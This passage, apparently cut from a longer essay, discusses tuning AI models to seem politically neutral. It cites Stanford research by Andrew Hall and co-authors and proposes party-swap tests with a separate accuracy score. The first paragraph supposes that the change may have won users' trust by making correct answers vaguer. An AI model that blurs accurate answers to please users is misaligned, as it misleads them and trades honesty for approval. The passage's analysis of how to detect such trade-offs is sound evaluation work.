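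Training a model on users' impressions of bias carries a similar risk. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. The change is an improvement if the slant came from loaded wording or one-sided emphasis. If some of the slant came from correct answers that conservatives disliked, the change may have gained trust by making those answers vaguer.

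A developer can avoid much of this conflict by requiring the model to treat both sides equally, with the same tone and standard of evidence, rather than reach equal conclusions about them. The developer could test this by swapping the parties in otherwise identical claims, as researchers could with fact-checkers. Accuracy on settled political claims should be reported as a separate score. If new instructions raised even-handedness from 95% to 98% but cut that accuracy from 97% to 90%, the developer would see the drop and could reject the change.
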